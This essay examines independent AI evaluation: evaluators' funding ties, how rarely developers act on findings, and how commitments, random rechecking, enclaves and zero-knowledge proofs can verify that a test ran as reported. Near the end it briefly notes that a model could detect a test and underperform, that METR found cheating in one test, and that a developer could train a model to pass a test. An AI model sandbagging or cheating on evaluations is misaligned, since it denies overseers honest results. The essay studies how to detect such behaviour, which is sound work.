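Donors and colleagues can also bias evaluators. In November, Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, complained that the forum's members share staff, board members and funders, many of them connected to effective altruism. This movement tries to use money and careers to do the most good, and its donors have paid for much of the work on catastrophic AI risk. One METR board member was previously a founding adviser at Transluce. The head of Guidelight, another organization Bak-Coleman discusses, had worked for OpenAI and for a philanthropic adviser.

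Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that other critics have also attacked evaluators for ties to the movement. These ties could lead an evaluator to exaggerate danger, since its donors already believe AI is dangerous, while ties to AI companies could lead it to play the danger down. The two biases won't necessarily cancel out, and a reader can't tell from a list of donors which is stronger in a particular report. Bak-Coleman has a point of view too, and dismisses warnings that AI may soon destroy humanity as "crank claims".

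Shared backgrounds are hard to avoid in a small field, because many of the people who know how to test an advanced model learned by working for a developer or one of these organizations. Excluding them all would leave evaluators who were independent but easier to fool. A better protection is to have several evaluators with different funders examine the same question and publish their disagreements. The forum's letter also calls for this, though organizations that share donors would add less protection than the same number of separately funded ones.

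An independent evaluator can still be incompetent. An honest auditor could have produced the New York bias audit that used random scores. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about the science of testing advanced models as well as about evaluators' independence. In its account of its six days at OpenAI, for example, METR says that one of its AI assistants missed a large amount of data while making an early chart, and that the investigators didn't notice for some time.

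### Whether companies act on the findings

An independent and competent evaluation may still change nothing. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examined 449 reports from governments, universities and evaluation organizations. The reports contained 1,120 findings about advanced models. The researchers classed 211 of these as evidence of a possible safety hazard in an identifiable model or developer, and 179 of those 211 met their criteria for significant risk.

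The researchers found no specific, proportionate and publicly documented company response to 154 of the 179 findings (86%). To count, a response had to be a concrete step, such as changing the model or restricting access, that the company explicitly linked to the finding. Governments or other policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case led to binding action.

A developer might fix a problem without announcing it, or announce the fix without crediting the evaluator, so the figures don't show that companies ignored 86% of the warnings. The share of findings that led to a suitable response could be anywhere from 14%, if companies publicized every such response, to 100%, if they addressed the rest without publicizing it.

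The Belfer researchers compare AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transportation and finance. They recommend formal procedures for responding to findings and checking the remedies. For example, a rule could require developers to answer each significant finding publicly within 60 days and let the evaluator test any claimed fix. A developer could still reject a finding it thought was wrong, but would have to explain why.

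## Technical proofs that an evaluation was run as reported

Developers don't want to share their models with outside evaluators, and evaluators don't want to share their test questions, because a developer could train its model on them. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes running the test inside protected hardware that neither side can look into. Commitments, random rechecking and zero-knowledge proofs also let outsiders check a result without seeing everything behind it. All four methods can show that somebody ran a calculation on the stated inputs, but not that the inputs were complete or that the test was hard enough.

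### Commitments

A cryptographic commitment lets a developer commit to a model file without revealing it. The developer runs the file through a hash function, a public formula that turns any file into a short string of characters, and publishes the string. Changing one number in the file would produce a completely different string. If the developer later gives the file to an evaluator, the evaluator can hash it again and check that the result matches the published string. An evaluator can commit to its test questions in the same way, and a developer can commit to its list of planned runs before it knows the results.

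According to *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), a commitment must be hiding, meaning that the string reveals nothing about the file, and binding, meaning that nobody can find another file with the same string. A plain hash does not hide a file that is easy to guess. If a developer hashes the sentence "We will allow 10 attempts", an outsider can hash the same sentence with every number from 1 to 100 and see which one matches. Adding a long random number to the file before hashing it prevents this.

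An employer can also commit to a million applicant records with a single hash. It hashes each record, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until one hash remains. Later it can prove that a particular record was in the original file by revealing that record and about 20 of the intermediate hashes, while keeping the other records private.

Readers have to trust the hash function and whoever recorded the date of the commitment. Hashing even a very large model takes little longer than reading the file. But a developer could commit to ten versions of its model, test them all and reveal only the one with the most reassuring result. A public log of all its commitments would at least show that it had made nine others. A commitment also doesn't prove that anybody ran the committed model.

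### Random rechecking

An auditor who can't check every record can check a random sample. If a share *s* of the records is false, the chance that *k* random records include at least one false one is

1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*

If 5% of the records are false, an auditor who checks 59 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one false record, because 0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.05. If 1% are false, the auditor needs to check 299. A sample of 59 works about as well for 100,000 applicants as for 2,000. The employer must commit to the whole file before someone else draws the sample. Otherwise, it could correct only the records that the auditor is going to check.

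Even if the auditor finds no false records among the 59, the file could still contain enough of them to change the result. Suppose an employer reports that its tool selected 500 of 1,000 men and 450 of 1,000 women, an impact ratio of 0.90. If the employer listed 100 rejected women as selected, only 5% of its 2,000 records are false, but the true ratio is 0.70. As few as 51 such changes would hide a ratio below 0.8. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one of those 51, the auditor would need to check 116 random records from the whole file, or only 25 from the 450 women listed as selected. The auditor also needs something reliable to compare each record with, such as the applicant's own copy of a rejection email.

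An auditor can recheck parts of an AI model's calculation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to all the intermediate values in a run and then reveals those along a path through the network. On Llama-2-7B, a model with seven billion weights (the numbers a model learns in training), committing took 5.8 milliseconds and checking took about 12. zkLLM, an older zero-knowledge system, took 388 seconds to prove the same model's calculation. The faster method is less private because each proof includes some of the model's weights. *ReplayAudit* (2026), which applies the method to companies that fine-tune models for others, cites a paper by Lim and Yong that extends sampled proofs to models with up to 70 billion weights.

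Rechecking needs many more samples if the audited party draws them itself. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes a system that calculates the random choices from the provider's own commitment, so the provider can produce a proof without waiting for an auditor. A dishonest provider could keep altering its commitment until the sample missed the false parts. To allow for up to 2⁶⁴ attempts, the system makes 315 checks per response. It makes 153 checks when the random numbers come from outside, but that setting also accepts a one-in-a-million chance of error instead of one in a trillion. The system took 450 seconds to produce such a proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters.

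Even with 315 checks, a provider could skip just under half of the computation on every response and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth would take 2,073 checks. Song considers the looser limit adequate for catching common kinds of cheating, such as sending a request to a cheaper model, which makes every part of the calculation wrong.

Random rechecking is poor at finding rare falsehoods. If a developer ran 500 hacking attempts and altered the record of the only one that succeeded, a random sample of 59 transcripts would include it 12% of the time. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, one success can matter more than 499 failures, so an auditor would need to check all 500 transcripts.

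### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a sealed-off part of a computer. The hardware encrypts the enclave's memory so that even the machine's owner shouldn't be able to read or alter what happens inside. An audit under Schnabl and colleagues' protocol goes as follows.

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test code and questions.
2. The enclave starts from a published software image and creates an encryption key. The hardware signs a statement recording the software and the key.
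3. The developer and the auditor check the signature. The developer then encrypts its model for the enclave, and the auditor does the same with the code and questions.
4. The enclave decrypts these files, runs the test and produces one overall result.
5. The hardware signs a statement that links the hashes of the model, code and questions to the result. The enclave publishes the statement in a public log.

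Customers can later use the model through another enclave, which stops if the model's hash doesn't match the one in the log. Each answer comes with a signed statement that the audited model produced it. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. A hash helps because any change to the model produces a new one. But a new hash doesn't show whether the change is trivial or dangerous, so a developer that updates its model often would have to repeat the audit after each update.

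Readers must trust the company that makes the hardware. In the prototype this was Amazon, which also rents out the machines. Schnabl and colleagues cite several attacks on this kind of hardware, including one that exploited how a computer addresses its memory. The parties could repeat the audit on hardware from several makers and let readers decide which signatures to believe. That would make a false result harder to pass off, but a flaw in any one maker's hardware could then leak the model or the questions.

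The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, on ordinary processors instead of the graphics chips (GPUs) that usually run AI.

| | Enclave | Ordinary GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Time for 100,000 tokens | 15 hours | 8 minutes |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 51.4% | 58.9% |

By these prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's summary gives 21.7 times, which is the ratio for ordinary processors without an enclave. Adding the enclave multiplies that by 2.2. Schnabl and colleagues expect the overhead to fall to as little as five times on GPUs that support enclaves. In 2025, however, such enclaves couldn't span several GPUs, which the largest models require.

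Most of the gap in test scores probably arises because the researchers had to compress the model to fit it into the enclave. The hardware can attest that one file is a compressed copy of another, but not that the two models behave alike. If the developer sells the full model, an audit of the compressed one tests a different product from the one customers use.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a statement about private data without revealing the data. For example, a developer could prove that the model inside a published commitment gave a particular answer to a question, without revealing the model's weights. Yadav and colleagues list three requirements: an honest party can always convince the checker, a dishonest party has almost no chance of doing so, and the checker learns nothing except that the statement is true.

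To produce the proof, the developer's software breaks the model's calculation into a very long list of simple equations, such as one number times another equals a third. It then encodes all the numbers so that a mistake in even one equation changes most of the encoding. The checker tests the encoding at a few random points, where a false calculation would almost certainly show up. These proofs take so much computation because of the extra work of encoding.

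South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, applied the idea to test results. The developer proves that its model gave each answer on a test, then publishes the proofs with the model's hash and the score. A customer who later doubts an answer from the product can demand proof that a model with the same hash can produce it. The largest language model they tested had only 250,000 parameters, and proving a single token took 46 minutes and required a 219-gigabyte key.

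Researchers have also applied these proofs to fairness. *FairProof* took 1.17 minutes per person to certify the decisions of small networks on a standard dataset. A year later, *FairZK* (Zhang and Dong, 2025) proved the fairness of a model with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds.

The computation these proofs require fell quickly in 2026. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reached models with 13 billion parameters in October. On November 2, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which the company built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. They tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, whose weights anyone can download, rather than on Claude. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) described a competing system the same month.

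| | Largest language model tested | Time for one proof | Length of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | 250,000 parameters | 46 minutes | One new token |
| *zkLLMPoT* | 13 billion | 131 seconds | 512 tokens |
| FlashProve | 400 billion, of which each token uses about 17 billion | About 9 seconds on average | 1,024 tokens |
| Sable | 32 billion | 93 seconds | 4,096 tokens |

These systems ran on different machines and prove somewhat different things, so their times are more useful for seeing the trend than for ranking the systems. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that FlashProve's overhead was about 72 times what it takes to run the model normally, and 94 times at the heaviest load. The developer also spends 39 minutes committing to the model, which it does once for about 16 million requests. Checking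 a proof takes about 17 seconds.

Sable's overhead was 41 to 50 times, which came to 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. At that price, a 500-question test would cost $32 to prove, even if each question and its answer together filled 4,096 tokens. Cost is therefore no longer a good reason to avoid proving a short test on a model of this size.

### What readers of a zero-knowledge proof still have to trust

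A zero-knowledge proof doesn't require an honest chip maker, but the 2024 system needed a set of shared random numbers, and anyone who kept the secrets used to create them could forge proofs. Many volunteers created the numbers together, so the system was safe if at least one of them destroyed their secret. FlashProve and Sable rely on hash functions instead.

The software can still contain mistakes. FlashProve's makers used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify the protocol, but Pogorelec notes that they don't promise that their paper, the verified protocol and the running code all match.

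Current systems also prove the computations of a slightly different model from the one companies normally run. Ordinary AI chips round their results, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers. A tiny difference can change one token and then every token after it. Proofs need exact arithmetic, so researchers replace the original model with a version that uses only whole numbers.

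Solberg found that the original and whole-number versions of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most likely next token at 86.3% of positions. On two other models, the whole-number version scored within 1.7 percentage points of the original on standard tests. That is close enough for many purposes, but it doesn't show that the two versions refuse dangerous requests equally often. A developer willing to accept the loss in quality could remove the doubt by giving customers the same whole-number version. Song's spot checks don't need a whole-number version because they accept any result within normal rounding error.

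Each system also has narrower limits. According to Solberg, a FlashProve proof checks only one token by default, the one that follows a passage. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but less strictly. FlashProve also can't detect when a provider cuts a reply short. Solberg is describing a competitor, but also acknowledges Sable's main weakness, which is that its proofs aren't zero-knowledge. About 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights, so Sable suits models that anyone can already download.

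If the developer makes the proof later, it shows only that the committed model could have produced the answer. South and colleagues acknowledge that another model might have produced it at the time, but argue that a provider that passes enough varied challenges is, for practical purposes, using the model it claims to use.

### A bias audit

The employer in the earlier example, whose tool selected 500 of 1,000 men and 350 of 1,000 women for a true ratio of 0.70, could commit to its applicant file. An auditor would then recheck random records, and a zero-knowledge proof would show that the published ratio follows from the file without revealing anyone's race or sex. An impact ratio takes only counting and division, so this proof would require far less computation than one about a language model. With enough rechecking, the auditor would probably catch the employer if it listed 100 rejected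 women as selected.

It could instead delete 222 of the rejected women before committing to the file. The tool would then appear to have selected 350 of 778 women, or 45%, and the ratio would be 0.90. Every remaining record is true, so the auditor could recheck all 1,778 of them and find nothing wrong. The zero-knowledge proof would correctly confirm that the ratio in the file is 0.90, and an enclave would sign the same result.

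To discover the deletions, the auditor needs evidence that the employer doesn't control. Applicants could provide it if each of them received a receipt and could check whether the employer's commitment included their record. Even if each of the 222 women had only a 2% chance of checking, the chance that at least one would notice is about 99% (1 − 0.98²²²). Local Law 144 doesn't require anything like this. Receipts wouldn't help with applicants whose race or sex the employer never recorded.

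*FairProof* certifies that changing a person's race or sex, even along with small changes to their other details, would not change the decision. A tool that ignores sex but marks people down for time out of work could pass this test and still select far fewer women. The certificate would be correct, but it wouldn't contain the impact ratio that New York requires. The system also guarantees that the company uses the same model for everyone, which a New York bias audit can't do.

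### A dangerous-capability evaluation

Suppose a developer wants to show that its model can't carry out 20 hacking tasks. An outside evaluator commits to the tasks, and the developer commits to the model and a list of planned runs. Both load their files into an enclave, which signs a score of 0 out of 20. Readers now have good evidence that the developer didn't swap the model, see the tasks in advance or drop an unfavorable run from the list. With most model reports, readers have only the developer's word on these points.

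Even with a signature, 20 failures rule out only success rates above about 14%. The hardware would also sign the score if the prompts were poor or if the model detected the test and performed below its ability. South and colleagues point out that a developer could train a model to do well on a particular test, give customers that same model and pass every check.

Secrecy can make a weak test harder to notice. The enclave in *Attestable Audits* releases one overall result, so readers wouldn't see cheating of the kind METR found when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. Publishing every answer with its proof would let outsiders look for such problems and calculate results the developer hadn't thought of, but it could also reveal dangerous instructions. To avoid that, a few vetted evaluators could read the full transcripts, with only the score and its proof published.

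Long tests are harder to prove than short ones. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 a million tokens for one biology test, while the longest text that Solberg proved with Sable was 16,384 tokens, and that proof took 398 seconds. Proving 61 pieces of that length separately would not cover the whole test, because the model can use all the earlier text at each step, and the amount of computation this takes grows with the square of the length.

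When a test has the model use tools, a proof can show that the model wrote a particular command but not that the target computer gave the response recorded in the log. Song explicitly does not prove that outside tools' responses are true. An enclave could cover both the command and the response if the simulated target also ran inside it.

These methods cannot verify most of what happens in an evaluation with human participants. For its biology and chemistry exercise with Mythos 5.2, Anthropic could have committed to the instructions and grading rules beforehand, and outsiders could have regraded a random sample of the teams' reports. But no hash or signature could show how hard the participants tried, or whether they were as skilled as the people Anthropic was worried about.
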